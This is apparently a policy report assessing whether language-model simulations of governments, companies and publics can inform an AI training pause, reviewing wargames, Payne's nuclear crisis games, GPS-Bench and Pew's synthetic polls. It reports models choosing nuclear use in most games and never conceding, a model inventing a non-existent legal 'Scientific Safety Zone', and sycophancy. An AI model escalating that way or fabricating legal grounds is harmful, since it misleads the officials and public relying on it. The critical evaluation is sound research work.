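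The model's prompt listed Russian priorities, gave weights to institutions such as the security services, and penalised escalation. When Norway tried to board the platform, the model sent armed coastguard ships, protested at the UN Security Council, banned exports of Arctic crude oil and released staged footage of the boarding. This divided the allies, some of whom wanted to keep pressing while others feared losing the public argument.

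The attachés and four outside experts on Russia reviewed the model's play. They found it coherent and recognisably Russian in its use of ambiguity and deniable pressure, but too rational. The model never threatened to use nuclear weapons, never approached another leader personally and never acted out of proportion. It also increased pressure in steady steps that sometimes seemed unrelated to NATO's moves. Wolfe attributes the caution partly to the penalty for escalation, so it is unclear how much came from the model.

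The model also made factual mistakes. It offered Poland better terms on liquefied natural gas, which Russia does not export to Poland. It also invented a "Scientific Safety Zone" based on a maritime safety convention that does not provide for one, as the Latvian attaché pointed out during the game. The false claim was still useful because the allies had to work out how to answer a legal argument that sounded plausible but had no basis. A simulated AI company could similarly claim that a treaty's exemption for safety research covers its next big training run, and the drafters could then close the loophole.

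The exercise is weak evidence that models decide as people do. It was a single game, and no human team played Russia for comparison. The experts judged whether the moves seemed Russian, which tests face validity. They were better placed than most to judge this, but they could not know what the Russian government would have done.

### Nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of games

Kenneth Payne of King's College London obtained far more violent results in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026). He had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two invented nuclear powers. Each pair of models played six games and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games. In every turn, both leaders announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The 30 available actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

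At least one side used tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of games. In 76 per cent, at least one side threatened a strategic nuclear attack, the kind that destroys a country. The table shows how often each model did each of these. It counts games a model played against itself once for each side, but leaves them out of the wins.

| | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
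| Used tactical nuclear weapons | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Reached strategic nuclear threats | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| Reached strategic nuclear war | 0% | 7% | 14% |
| Wins without a deadline | 6 of 6 | 1 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| Wins with a deadline | 2 of 6 | 3 of 8 | 6 of 8 |

Only one of the three strategic nuclear wars was deliberate, and Gemini chose it. The other two depended on a rule Payne wrote into the simulation, under which accidents occasionally replaced a leader's choice with a more extreme one. Both times, GPT-5.2 had chosen a drastic step short of all-out war, and an accident turned it into all-out war.

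GPT-5.2 played very differently when games had a deadline. Without one, it was restrained and lost every game against another model. When the scenario set a final turn, it used tactical nuclear weapons in every game and won six of its eight games against other models. Payne acknowledges that the games with deadlines also had different scenarios, so the deadline may not fully explain the change.

In more than 300 turns of play, no model chose any of the eight actions, out of 30, that ranged from a minimal concession to complete surrender. The mildest action they chose was to return to the starting position, which made up 6.9 per cent of actions.

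Payne's simulations had no human players, so they can't show how much of this behaviour is peculiar to language models. People might also use nuclear weapons freely in a game with fictional countries, a long list of military options and a winner at the end. Payne argues that such simulations are useful for strategic analysis only if researchers calibrate them against known patterns of human reasoning.

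### What the critics found

The "category error" objection to games between models comes from Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*. They call Payne's work thoughtful but say that such games provide data about models, not people. They also think the escalation is roughly to be expected, because the classic texts on nuclear strategy deal mainly with threats and resolve, and much less has been written about how to calm a crisis or end a limited nuclear war.

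A team writing later in War on the Rocks tested a different explanation. In its game, models played the leaders of Red and Blue, two nuclear powers with a long-running border dispute, and could describe any move they liked. With no set objectives, the leaders made nuclear demonstrations but avoided war, even when Red received new tactical nuclear weapons. When the team then told Red to settle the dispute on its own terms, the game escalated to nuclear conflict.

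The team suggests that escalation depends on the objectives a game sets rather than on the model's disposition. It ran each version only a few times and admits that it cannot separate the two explanations. Its game also differed from Payne's, in which leaders had goals from the start and chose from a list.

The two explanations are compatible. The training text was presumably the same in all three versions, so it cannot by itself explain why only the third escalated. But it may explain why a model that has to win a dispute makes nuclear threats instead of using a long blockade or trading territory. The other studies fit this reading. GPT-5.2 used nuclear weapons in Payne's games but talked mostly about stability and cooperation in the student exercises. In the George Mason game, an older OpenAI model with an explicit penalty for escalation never made a nuclear threat. It would be wrong to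 call any of these models simply hawkish or dovish.

### The same dispute about a pause

Suppose a simulated pause between the US and China collapses in 80 of 100 runs. If Panda and Reddie are right, this result is not evidence about whether the two governments would keep a real agreement. It could still be useful if the governments took advice from similar models, since both might receive warnings that the other side was about to cheat. Training text may help explain this result too. People have written a great deal about AI races and arms races, but there has never been a long pause on frontier training for them to describe, so a model may be more likely to generate a collapse than a pause that holds.

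If the objectives are the cause, the designer should look first at the aims on the role sheets. The AI company in the earlier examples wants to stay within three months of the lead, and that line alone might make the pause fail. Real companies do want to stay ahead, so deleting the line would not make the simulation neutral. It would be better to run the debate several times with different defensible aims, such as staying ahead, avoiding losses or matching competitors. If the pause fails under only one aim, the result depends on what the companies want, and people can then ask which aim best fits real companies.

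Payne's deadlines raise a more specific problem, because many proposed pauses have an end date. A simulated company that is behind in month 17 of an 18-month pause may take a gamble it would not take in an open-ended one. Real companies might do the same, so the effect is not necessarily an error. A designer can test whether the deadline causes the result by running one version with a fixed end date and another with a hidden one, as in the AI race.

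The unused concessions may be the most important warning, because a pause requires every developer that signs it to give something up. If the agents never choose even the smallest concession in trial runs, the simulated negotiations will fail whatever the treaty's terms. Before using such a simulation to compare treaties, a designer could check that the agents accept a deal so generous that any real company would take it.

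## Whether simulated stakeholders match the policy record

The human players in those games were also pretending to be governments and companies, so a stricter test compares what simulated stakeholders do with what real ones did. GPS-Bench, a benchmark that appeared in September 2026, does this for AI policy, but it has no scored results for a training pause.

### How GPS-Bench works

*GPS-BENCH* (Le, Bui and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,233 AI policy instruments, including bills, regulations and export controls. For 679 cases, human annotators recorded which actors the measure affected, what those actors did, and whether the measure helped or harmed them. A language model labelled another 4,235 records, mainly for training. The downloadable version may be smaller, since its dataset card, *GPS-Bench*, lists 984 instruments.

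The benchmark has 34 stakeholder roles, such as regulators, startups, insurers and consumers. The roles are record-grounded, drawing on votes, lobbying disclosures, company filings and other dated documents. Measures from before 2024 provide examples and training data, and measures from 2024 onwards provide the test. The benchmark scores three questions:

- Does the measure pass?
- Which of the 34 roles does it affect?
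- Does it help or harm each affected actor?

For the first question, Le and colleagues use balanced accuracy, which is the average of two shares: the passed measures that a forecaster predicts correctly and the failed measures that the forecaster predicts correctly. Suppose 10 of 100 measures pass. A forecaster who predicts that every measure will fail is right 90 per cent of the time but has a balanced accuracy of (0 + 1)/2, or 0.5, no better than tossing a coin.

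The third question is scored by macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for "helped" and "harmed". The F1 score for "helped" is twice the number of correct "helped" predictions, divided by the sum of all "helped" predictions and all actors the policy helped. The score for "harmed" works the same way. Suppose a policy helps six actors and harms four, and a model labels seven as helped, five correctly, and three as harmed, two correctly. Its F1 scores are 10/13 and 4/7, so its macro-F1 is 0.67. In GPS-Bench, always giving the more common answer scores 0.39.

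Some of the labels are debatable. The record for the US CHIPS and Science Act, which subsidises chip factories, lists Intel as harmed because the government later turned Intel's grants into a stake of about 10 per cent in the company. A model could reasonably answer that the subsidies helped Intel and be marked wrong.

### One model against many agents

The central experiment tests whether dividing a case among simulated stakeholders improves the forecast. In the first version, a single model receives the measure's name and summary and predicts whether each affected actor gains or loses. In the second, a separate agent plays each actor and predicts only that actor's outcome. In the third, the agents also receive one another's predictions and can revise their own once. None of the models was trained for the task. The table shows their macro-F1 scores.

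| Who makes the forecast | GPT-3.5 | DeepSeek-V3 | Qwen2.5-72B |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model, all actors | 0.77 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Separate agents | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.64 |
| Agents after one exchange | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.62 |

Le and colleagues use the GPT-3.5 column as their main result. They chose this old model because its training text officially ends in September 2021, long before the test measures. On an earlier set of 18 roles, the much newer Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.82 alone, 0.73 as separate agents and 0.71 after one exchange. A model working alone therefore did best in every case, though none of these models is close to the frontier of late 2026.

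Green and Armstrong found the reverse with human players, whose role play predicted decisions far better than individual judgement did. But those players negotiated until they reached a decision, while the agents in GPS-Bench only report how a law affects them. An outsider may judge those effects just as well.

Le and colleagues attribute the gap to the information each agent lacks. Whether a law helps one actor depends partly on how it affects others, and a single model can consider them all together. Another possible explanation is that the prompts tell each agent to reason "only from your own interests", while the single model takes the view of a neutral analyst. Asking a neutral analyst about one actor at a time would show how much of the gap comes from playing a role.

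The role-playing agents were especially bad at judging whether a measure affected them. A typical measure affects about five of the 34 roles, but far more of the agents said they were affected. GPT-3.5 had an F1 of 0.39 when run as a single model and 0.25 when run as separate agents. Answering yes for all 34 roles would score about (2 × 5)/(34 + 5), or 0.26.

### Whether talking helps

After three rounds of messages, the agents scored 0.70 on who gains and loses, compared with 0.65 for separate agents. Le and colleagues infer that communication restores some of the missing context. That inference is doubtful, because they do not say which model scored 0.70, and their longer experiments show no consistent gain. On 20 measures, Qwen's agents scored 0.735 before any communication. Over 20 rounds, the score fell to 0.65 when agents lobbied chosen partners and to 0.69 when they addressed everybody.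 It barely changed, at 0.73, when they debated as adversaries.

A difference of 0.05 may also be noise. The appendix gives scores of 0.56, 0.62 and 0.64 for Qwen's separate agents in what appears to be the same condition.

Le and colleagues also claim that an exchange improves forecasts when each agent holds private evidence. This is consistent with the table, because the agents there all read the same summary and had little except opinions to share. If only the chipmaker knows that a clause exempts its older chips, telling the regulator could improve the regulator's forecast. The claim is plausible, but the paper reports no score for it. A fair test would include a single model that reads everyone's private evidence. If that model does as well as the agents, their exchange has only given them information that the designer had withheld.

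### Predicting whether a measure passes

The multi-agent system has its highest score on passage, but this is also the least trustworthy result.

| Information used | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|
| Jurisdiction only | 0.86 |
| The measure | 0.80 |
| The measure and the events leading up to it | 0.89 |
| The measure and a multi-agent simulation | 0.96 (contaminated) |

Le and colleagues mark the 0.96 as contaminated and keep it only as an upper bound, so it is not evidence that simulated debate improves forecasts. The simple rule based on jurisdiction does well because few US federal bills become law. Of the 558 AI-related bills the researchers found across six Congresses, 14 did. A model given the measure itself does worse than this rule, and beats it by only 0.03 when also given the earlier events.

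Even the scores without agents may be too high. Le and colleagues removed phrases such as "signed into law" from the prompts, but they acknowledge in their appendix that the summaries still reveal the outcome of most US bills. When they gave three models only the titles and jurisdictions of 329 US bills, the scores fell to between 0.51 and 0.55. Removing the summaries may not explain the whole drop, because limiting the test to the US also removes differences between countries that make outcomes easier to predict.

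### What an actor's record adds

Designers often try to improve a role by describing it in more detail. Le and colleagues tested this by adding what each actor does, wants and fears. On the question of who gains and loses, the score for GPT-3.5's separate agents rose from 0.64 to 0.70 and Qwen's rose from 0.56 to 0.64, but DeepSeek's fell from 0.61 to 0.45. Adding 16 labelled examples from before 2024 raised all three scores to between 0.70 and 0.72.

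The researchers conclude that agents need grounding in observed behaviour, not just richer descriptions. But the examples given to the models came from a mixture of actors and showed only whether earlier laws had helped or harmed those actors. The examples may have taught the models how the annotators apply the labels rather than how any particular actor behaves. The same kind of examples also improved DeepSeek and Qwen when each worked as a single model.

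Another experiment is a better test of documented behaviour, because it gives each agent the history of the actor it represents. The agents had to predict which of 15 public actions, such as lobbying, suing or complying, the actor took in response to a measure, and they could choose several or none. Adding the history raised Qwen's micro-F1, which is calculated over all the predictions pooled together, from 0.13 to 0.25, and DeepSeek's from 0.15 to 0.18. Always predicting that the actor complies scored 0.12. The history clearly helped Qwen, but even its predictions were mostly wrong.

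Many of the errors came from agents acting when the real actor had done nothing. In about half of the 2,466 test cases, annotators had verified that the actor took no public action. Given a short list of the actor's past actions, Qwen recognised 1 per cent of these cases and DeepSeek 60 per cent. Given a more elaborate history, DeepSeek recognised 91 per cent of them but predicted almost none of the real actions. In a simulated debate about a pause, the AI companies might all issue statements and sue because the software prompts them every round, when several of the real companies would wait.

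Records are also better for some actors than others. Agents scored 0.94 at matching the recorded actions of legislators, 0.69 for companies and 0.57 for government agencies. The three scores do not all use the same measure, but the order makes sense because legislators leave a long series of recorded votes on defined questions, while companies and agencies have more freedom to choose when and how to respond. Much of what happens in a pause would depend on companies and agencies.

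Training on past cases helped more reliably than describing the actor. A small Qwen model that answered for one actor at a time improved from 0.604 to 0.716 after training on both human and machine labels. Le and colleagues also report a score of 0.85, but that test had only 12 broader roles and included labels written by a language model, so part of the score measures agreement with another model.

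Another experiment resembles adjudication in a wargame. One model described how an actor would publicly respond to a law, and a second judged whether the actor would be better or worse off. The judge was right 62 per cent of the time, the same as always giving the more common answer. This may be partly because the judge had to assess the effect of the response, while the annotators had labelled the effect of the law. For example, a company gains from lobbying that defeats a rule, even though the rule would have harmed it.

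### Coalitions and the NVIDIA and Microsoft example

Le and colleagues value the separate agents both for their accuracy and for their ability to propose joint action. Each agent could propose an exchange with a named partner, specifying what each side would provide, without access to the partner's own proposal. The agents made 74 proposals across 15 instruments, of which 14 were reciprocated, forming seven pairs.

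One pair was NVIDIA and Microsoft. Each independently proposed working with the other to provide computing power for the NAIRR pilot, a US federal programme that gives researchers access to AI resources. In the real programme, NVIDIA contributed $30 million and Microsoft contributed $20 million.

The two companies did not make a deal with each other. Le and colleagues point out that they were among six firms that made parallel commitments to the same programme. The simulation was right about two of the contributors but wrong that they had a bilateral arrangement.

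Even the correct part is weaker evidence than it appears. NVIDIA and Microsoft are obvious partners because NVIDIA sells AI chips and Microsoft rents out computing power. Both were also among the partners that agents approached most often across all 15 instruments. The researchers kept the pilot out of their own training data because it dates from 2024, but the underlying Qwen model's earlier training data could have included it. The match is also only one of seven pairs. A better test would check all seven against the record and compare them with randomly chosen pairs of the same actors.

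A second simulation had 13 actors debate the 2022 American controls on chip exports to China. They formed 77 coalitions, none of which included both an American and a Chinese actor. When the prompt required each agent to include a rival, 37 of 72 coalitions had actors from both countries. Le and colleagues attribute the difference to the instruction. Even the agents required to cooperate did not bargain over the most advanced technology, which a pause would restrict. They made deals about older chips and verified limits below the frontier.

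Argument alone had almost no effect. In a run about the same controls, ten agents sent 270 messages trying to persuade or recruit one another, and no recipient changed its position. By contrast, the Korean agents in Jang and colleagues' debates changed sides readily unless the prompt restated their original positions. Researchers can't infer from either behaviour how persuadable a real chipmaker is.

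### Leakage and forecasts made in advance

Leakage can inflate any score that compares a simulation with past events. The model can get the outcome from its training text, a summary written after the event, or a later document in the actor's file. Removing later documents from the file doesn't remove what the model learned in training.

A model's official cutoff date is not a reliable safeguard either. Le and colleagues asked models about six outcomes from 2023 or later. Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered all six correctly, and GPT-3.5 answered four, although its training text supposedly ends in 2021. Six questions are too few to measure how much GPT-3.5 had learned about later events, and it may have guessed some answers, but the result weakens the main reason for using such an old model. A small Qwen model answered only one correctly, yet in another test it reproduced many events from after its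 cutoff.

Researchers can disguise a case by removing names and dates, though a model may still recognise a famous one. They can also invent cases, which cannot be in any model's training data. An earlier version of the system predicted the outcome its designers considered correct for all eight invented measures. The designers had based those outcomes on their own theory of political incentives, so the test showed only that the model's predictions matched that theory.

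Registering forecasts before the event avoids leakage and prevents researchers from adjusting the prompt until the model gives the right answer. Le and colleagues have 68 dated forecasts to score when the current US Congress ends on 3 January 2027. They have to wait because a bill can pass at any time but counts as failed only when Congress adjourns. Recent cases therefore include very few failures. For one model with a training cutoff of January 2025, 19 usable American bills were too recent to appear in the training data, and 18 of them had passed.

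The 68 forecasts will be a fair test but probably not very informative. If these bills pass at the same rate as the 558 earlier ones, fewer than two will become law. Predicting that every bill will fail would then be right about 97 per cent of the time, and balanced accuracy would depend on one or two bills. Scoring the probability given to each bill would be more informative than scoring yes-or-no answers. The results will also show only how well the forecasts predict whether bills pass, not which actors a law affects or how they respond.

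### The dispute over simulated societies

GPS-Bench is part of a wider debate about using language models in place of people. Since the 1970s, social scientists have built agent-based models, in which many simulated individuals follow rules and interact. Critics complained that the rules were too simple and that researchers seldom compared the results with reality. Language models make the individuals more lifelike, but Larooij and Törnberg (2025) argue in *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?* that using these models probably makes the lack of comparison with reality worse.

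Larooij and Törnberg reviewed 35 studies of interacting language-model agents and list 12 that used comparison with human data as a main method of validation. Others asked experts, paid online workers or another language model whether the agents seemed believable, or pointed out that the simulation reproduced a familiar pattern such as an echo chamber. Le and colleagues count 15 of the 35 as relying on plausibility alone. In the published version of the review, *Validation is the central challenge for generative social simulation*, Larooij and Törnberg warn that a model may reproduce a familiar pattern because its training data included research describing that pattern.

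According to the review, language models make validation harder because nobody can trace why a model gave a particular answer, the same prompt can produce different answers, and models tend to exaggerate stereotypes of the groups they play. Larooij and Törnberg ask only for operational validity, which means that the output is accurate enough for its intended purpose, even if it does not copy society perfectly.

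Anthis, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method*, are more optimistic and set out an agenda for developing the method. They define a social simulation as one that generates "accurate and verifiable data" that researchers can use as if it came from human subjects. This definition requires checking simulations against people, so the two sides disagree more about how likely simulations are to pass that check than about whether they need it.

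The two papers also consider partly different kinds of simulation. Anthis and colleagues include those in which a model answers as a research participant would, while Larooij and Törnberg excluded synthetic surveys and required agents to affect one another. The difference matters because a model might predict the average survey answer well and still simulate a negotiation badly.

Other researchers have similar mixed feelings. In *Invasion of the Mind Snatchers*, Verhagen, Wijermans and colleagues (2025) describe both their worries and the potential for productive use. *llms as behavioral study participants* (2025), a post on a statistics blog, warns that there is "lots of room for overinterpreting noise", but says that predicting human behaviour is valuable enough to justify working out a rigorous method.

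The evidence so far favours sceptics of simulated policy debates. In GPS-Bench, a single model made better forecasts than interacting agents, and the most impressive multi-agent score was contaminated. The benchmark also shows that researchers can test such systems against real decisions, so relying on plausible transcripts is harder to excuse.

### A pause has almost no record to score against

No government has ever imposed a long pause on frontier training, so simulations cannot be tested against past pauses. Analogous cases are also scarce. An earlier dataset by Le and colleagues contains 57 governance cases, but only seven involve rivals who could not verify each other's restraint, such as the naval race between Britain and Germany. None of the seven dates from 2024 or later, the period reserved for testing.

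Of the proposals in Le and colleagues' work, a licence for training frontier models is the closest to a pause. In an early simulation, agents put the chance of adoption at 8 per cent in normal conditions, 72 per cent if the public blamed AI for high unemployment, and 82 per cent after an attack on the electricity grid. A separate policy brief gives 4 per cent. The researchers describe the figures for the different conditions as scenario estimates, not empirical predictions.

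A single outcome could barely distinguish a 4 per cent forecast that a licence will pass from an 8 per cent one. If no licence passes, that result had a probability of 0.96 under the first forecast and 0.92 under the second, so the evidence favours the first by a ratio of only 1.04 to 1. A good record on ordinary bills would not settle which forecast to trust either, because most ordinary bills do not require rival states to accept inspections or companies to leave expensive chips idle.

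Researchers can instead test parts of a pause that have precedents, such as how chipmakers respond to a new threshold, whether regulators use their inspection powers, and how governments retaliate against trade restrictions. But a simulation that predicts each part well can still be wrong about the pause as a whole. If a pause depends on five steps, and a simulation predicts each correctly 90 per cent of the time with independent errors, it will get all five right only 59 per cent of the time.

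Research teams can also register forecasts about smaller decisions whose outcomes will soon be known. For example, Anthropic's delay to its next training run was due to last until at least January 2027. Before then, a team could record its simulated Anthropic's prediction of what the company will do, along with a prediction from a single model given the same documents. A few dozen such forecasts would test simulated AI companies on decisions much more like a pause than the average bill in Congress is.

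## What governments can and cannot learn from these simulations

How much proof a simulated debate needs depends on how officials use it. If a simulated company points out a loophole in a draft law, a lawyer can check the draft, but officials can only learn from real companies whether industry supports the law. The uses below are ordered roughly from those that need the least proof to those that need the most.

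### Listing arguments and objections

Simulated debates help a government find objections to a policy only if the agents add something to the list a competent team would write unaided. Suppose the agents raise 60 distinct objections to a pause, the team already had 50 of them, and experts reject eight of the other ten. The simulation has contributed two objections, and the department has to decide whether they were worth the time it took to read the other 58. Nobody appears to have published such a comparison for AI policy. This gap matters less here than for other uses, because an expert can dismiss a bad objection in a few minutes.

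Two prototypes with links to the United Nations are meant for this kind of work. *KITA AI* (Mayoral-Macau, Lai and colleagues, 2026) describes a system designed around needs that UN stakeholders had expressed to the United Nations University. A language model proposes which groups a policy affects and what each group values, unless the user supplies both. Agents then debate under formal rules. Every objection must quote the argument it attacks, and an agent that leaves an objection to its argument unanswered concedes it. If the agents still disagree at the end, the system reports the disagreement as a result instead of forcing a single recommendation.

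For drafting a pause, knowing where the simulated parties disagree is more useful than a tally of their votes. If the simulated company and safety researcher agree on inspections but not on who may end the pause, drafters know which clause to look at next. But the disagreement may come from the role sheets, and a concession may only mean that the model failed to think of a reply. Mayoral-Macau and colleagues describe two checks. One reruns past policy debates with web searches limited to earlier dates. The other alters the facts of a past case to see whether the proposals change, which should expose leakage of the real outcome into the simulation. They give no scores for either check, so it is unclear how well the system does.

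In *OMOUAI* (Vasileiou, Rago and colleagues, 2026), the user enters a policy claim and argues about it with simulated stakeholders, with domain experts who argue only from evidence, or with devil's advocates who only attack. Each argument supports or attacks another and has a starting strength between 0 and 1. The language model sets this number for the personas' arguments, and the user's stated confidence sets it for the user's own. A fixed formula then calculates the strength of the original claim, which starts at a neutral 0.5.

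One of the available formulas, DF-QuAD, combines the strengths of all the supporting arguments into

*S* = 1 − (1 − *s*₁)(1 − *s*₂)…

and does the same for the attacking arguments to get *A*. If the claim starts at *τ*, it ends at *τ* + (1 − *τ*)(*S* − *A*) when *S* is at least as large as *A*, and at *τ* − *τ*(*A* − *S*) when it is smaller.

Suppose the claim in favor of a pause starts at a neutral 0.5, with one supporting argument of strength 0.8 and one opposing argument of strength 0.6. Its score rises to 0.60. If the model had rated the opposing argument at 0.9, the score would have fallen to 0.45. If an official then added another supporting argument of strength 0.8, it would rise to 0.53. Anyone can follow this arithmetic, which is an advantage over a model's unexplained verdict. But the strengths that the model and the official assigned determined whether the claim ended up above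 or below neutral.

In Vasileiou and colleagues' system, a user's intervention always moves the verdict in the direction the user intends. They consider this a merit, but it also means that the score is not an independent check on the user's opinion. They report no user study, so nobody knows whether the devil's advocates reduce sycophancy, the tendency of language models to agree with their users.

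### Finding gaps in a draft measure

Finding what a draft has left out requires knowing how things work in practice. In *How AI can transform policymaking*, Gilbert (2026) argues that British policies usually fail because nobody asked the questions that would have exposed their flaws, especially of the people who had to deliver them. For example, a 2014 reform of the probation service paid private companies by results, but data on reoffending took two years to arrive and nobody could attribute the results to a particular company. Ending the contracts early cost a further £467 million.

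A simulated probation officer might well have noticed the problem. But the ministry's own probation officers had objected too, and by Gilbert's account it went ahead anyway, so a simulated objection would probably not have stopped it.

*Before It Goes Public*, from Singapore's government technology agency (GovTech), describes Echo, a tool that looks for gaps in announcements by showing drafts to personas based on transcripts of real focus groups. In 2026 the team tried it on a sample announcement of a $2 billion top-up to a scheme that co-funds wage increases. A simulated small-business owner complained about cost and regulation, as employers in earlier focus groups had. A simulated "critical intellectual" asked what would change once the three years of funding ended. Better wording might address the business owner's complaint, but the question about funding concerns the policy itself. Two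 apt responses to one announcement only illustrate the idea. To test it, GovTech could count how often later focus groups confirm Echo's warnings and how often they raise something Echo missed.

A government could cheaply test how well simulated agents find gaps in an AI pause treaty. Drafters would remove 20 important clauses from an unpublished treaty, which no model could have read during training, and count how many of the omissions the agents notice. Human reviewers would get the same text and the same number of hours. Nobody appears to have done this for an AI law.

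### Preparing officials for a human exercise

The CIA and In-Q-Tel, a non-profit investment firm that serves US intelligence agencies, have tried a game in which people play beside simulated personas. *Snow Globe Multi-Player AI System* (Brennan, Grunspan and colleagues, 2025) describes an April 2025 session in which six people worked out a response to a geopolitical crisis between fictional countries. Each player chose one of six AI assistants, including a Pacifist, an Aggressor and a Tactician. The assistants advised the players and did not represent stakeholders. Players used them to orient themselves, look up facts, compare options and draft recommendations.

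In a survey afterwards, the players rated the experience 4.25 out of 5 on average, and three-quarters said their assistant had suggested a course of action they had not considered. Neither figure fits six answers, since three-quarters of six is four and a half. Four answers would fit both, which would mean that three people reported getting a new idea. Nobody reports having assessed whether the ideas were good.

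A better test would randomly assign officials to prepare with either a simulation or an ordinary briefing of the same length, then have judges score their performance in the human exercise without knowing how each official had prepared. No such trial seems to exist. Letting officials rehearse with simulations is still reasonable, because they lose only an afternoon if it doesn't help.

Governments could learn the wrong habits from these simulations. The models in Payne's nuclear crisis games never made a concession in more than 300 turns. An official who had practised only against such models might enter real talks about a pause expecting no concessions, and miss one that was offered.

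### Comparing versions of a measure

At least one language-model simulation has changed what officials do. For *What Makes LLM Agent Simulations Useful for Policy Practice?*, Li, Das and Shirado (2025) worked for 16 months with five members of a university's emergency preparedness team. In the first version of the simulation, 100 agents played students reacting online to a lockdown. The officials set it aside because much of the real conversation in an emergency happens in private channels, so they had no way to check the simulation.

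The researchers and officials turned instead to the annual graduation ceremony, where they could watch the crowd. GPT-4.1 generated the agents' goals and conversations, and ordinary software moved them through a model of the stadium. The officials kept noticing omissions that hadn't come up when the researchers first asked what the simulation needed. One asked about people with disabilities, and another pointed out that students would look for their families. Because the officials found these gaps by looking at a faulty simulation, and the agents did not find them, the exercise suggests another way to examine a pause, which is to show inspectors a crude simulation of their own work and ask them what is wrong with it.

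The final version had about 13,000 agents. In it, an ordinary, calm exit took about 20 minutes, as it had in reality, which persuaded the officials to test alternatives. Moving the volunteers who guide the crowd made little difference. When an unused exit in the north-west corner was opened, 80 per cent of the agents left in 23 per cent less time. The officials sent the proposal to open the exit for a feasibility review and adopted two others, on training volunteers and on separate procedures for different emergencies.

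This is the strongest evidence for any of the uses here, but the researchers did not test whether the changes make anyone safer, and they left a comparison with traditional crowd models for later. An extra exit close to a bottleneck would probably speed up any simulated crowd, so the language model may have contributed little to the 23 per cent.

Li and colleagues conclude that such simulations are most likely to be worth the effort when officials can observe a recurring baseline, control what they want to change, and discuss the results in operational terms. They name national security strategy as a field that often fails to meet these conditions. A pause fails the first two, because officials have never had an ordinary pause to observe and no single ministry controls what foreign developers do.

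Simulations could help governments test some parts of a pause in AI development. For example, a regulator could time its inspectors as they check the computing records of one data centre, reproduce that visit in a simulation, then use the simulation to compare announced and unannounced visits. It could not rank an 18-month treaty against a six-month ban in the same way.

### Forecasting reactions

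A simulation that forecasts reactions needs a record of predictions registered in advance, and it has to beat simpler methods. For governments and companies, the record so far is discouraging. In GPS-Bench, a single model did better than the interacting agents, and the outcomes of the benchmark's dated forecasts are not yet known.

*Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (2026), from the US polling organisation Pew Research Center, describes a large test of how well a recent model, Claude Opus 4.6, can stand in for the general public. Pew gave thousands of members of its survey panel a "digital twin", an agent with that person's characteristics, and the model answered three surveys from early 2026 on behalf of the twins. Pew's *Synthetic surveys and ‘timely and topical’ questions* (2026) reports that real approval of President Trump fell from 37 per cent in January to 34 per cent in April,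 while the twins' approval was 46 per cent both times. The twins were almost right about Democrats, but they overstated approval by 16 points in January and 19 in April among Republicans, whose opinion had shifted most since he took office.

That is a serious failure for this use, because a government that wants to know how people will react is asking about a change. The twins also did badly on data centres, a subject close to AI policy. Only 3 per cent of them had heard a lot about data centres, compared with 25 per cent of real adults. Pew ran the model on a low reasoning setting, and newer models might do better. But the twins had detailed profiles of real people, which a simulated public in a pause debate would probably lack.

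### Claiming support

Across nearly 300 questions, the twins' answers differed from real people's by an average of 12 percentage points, so a simulation could show 58 per cent support for a pause when only 46 per cent of real people support one.

Simulated publics also look more united than real ones. In Pew Research Center's *How well synthetic polls capture the diversity of public opinion* (2026), 98 per cent of simulated respondents thought China benefited more than the US from trade between the two countries, compared with 42 per cent of real adults. The error depends on the model. In a smaller comparison, GPT-5.1 produced a public with more extreme opinions than the real one, and Claude Opus 4.6 produced a more moderate one. A minister could therefore make the country look divided over a pause, or fairly relaxed about it, by choosing which model to use.

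More detailed personas may do better. Pereira and Xing's *AI use needs a cautionary pause* cites Stanford simulations of more than 1,000 people that reproduced their survey answers with 85 per cent accuracy. But the researchers first had to interview all those people in depth, and a government conducting such interviews could ask people about the pause directly.

Even a perfectly accurate simulation would not give a government the support of the real stakeholders. A simulated Anthropic can't sign an agreement or testify for a bill, and a company that learns its simulated version has endorsed a ban may be less inclined to endorse it. Pereira and Xing, who work at a policy institute in Singapore, point out that people judge policies partly by whether they feel consulted.

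### Shopping for an answer

A sponsor who wants a particular result can get it without faking anything. Suppose a model supports a ban in exactly half of all debates. By chance, about 18 per cent of batches of 30 debates will contain at least 18 that end in support. A sponsor who runs ten batches has an 86 per cent chance of getting at least one to publish. Rewriting the company's role sheet between batches, or replacing a sceptical economist with a friendly one, makes the desired result even easier to get. The psychologist Jamie Cummins found in a preprint on simulated survey respondents that a few such choices "can dramatically change" how well the simulated respondents match human data, according to Futurism's *Foolish Pollsters Are Now Just Asking AI What Voters Would Say*.

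The best protection is a plan fixed in advance. Before the first run, the department writes down the motion, the roles, the models, the number of runs and the scoring rule, and leaves a dated copy with somebody who has no stake in the answer, such as a national audit office. When it reports the results, it also publishes:

- every prompt, including the role sheets and the game master's instructions
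- the exact version and settings of each model
- all the runs, including those that crashed or that somebody stopped early
- any formula used for scoring and any changes people made to the agents' arguments

The last item matters for tools like OmouAI, which lets the user switch formulas in the middle of a debate.

A sponsor can get around these rules by rehearsing in private and then registering the version that worked. An outside team can catch this by writing its own role sheets from the same facts and repeating the study. Running the study with several models also helps, provided the department reports each model's results separately and doesn't choose among them afterwards. The department may be unable to publish everything if the role sheets contain the government's fallback position in a negotiation. In that case, reviewers with security clearance should see the full material, and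 the department should state in the public version what it has withheld.

### Passing off a transcript as consultation

Simulated opinion has already been mistaken for real opinion. The Straits Times article *It’s called ‘silicon sampling’ and it’s going to ruin public opinion polling* recounts how Axios reported findings that most people trusted their doctors and nurses, and later added an editor's note explaining that the findings came from a simulation by the start-up Aaru. Similarly, a transcript in which a simulated company accepts a pause could be quoted from a report's annex in a speech and mistaken for a real company's position.

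The KITA AI paper warns that the system's results are not consultations with the population, but people who read only a transcript will not see that warning. Every page of a transcript should therefore be labeled as simulated, and the speakers should have names like "simulated company" instead of the names of real firms.

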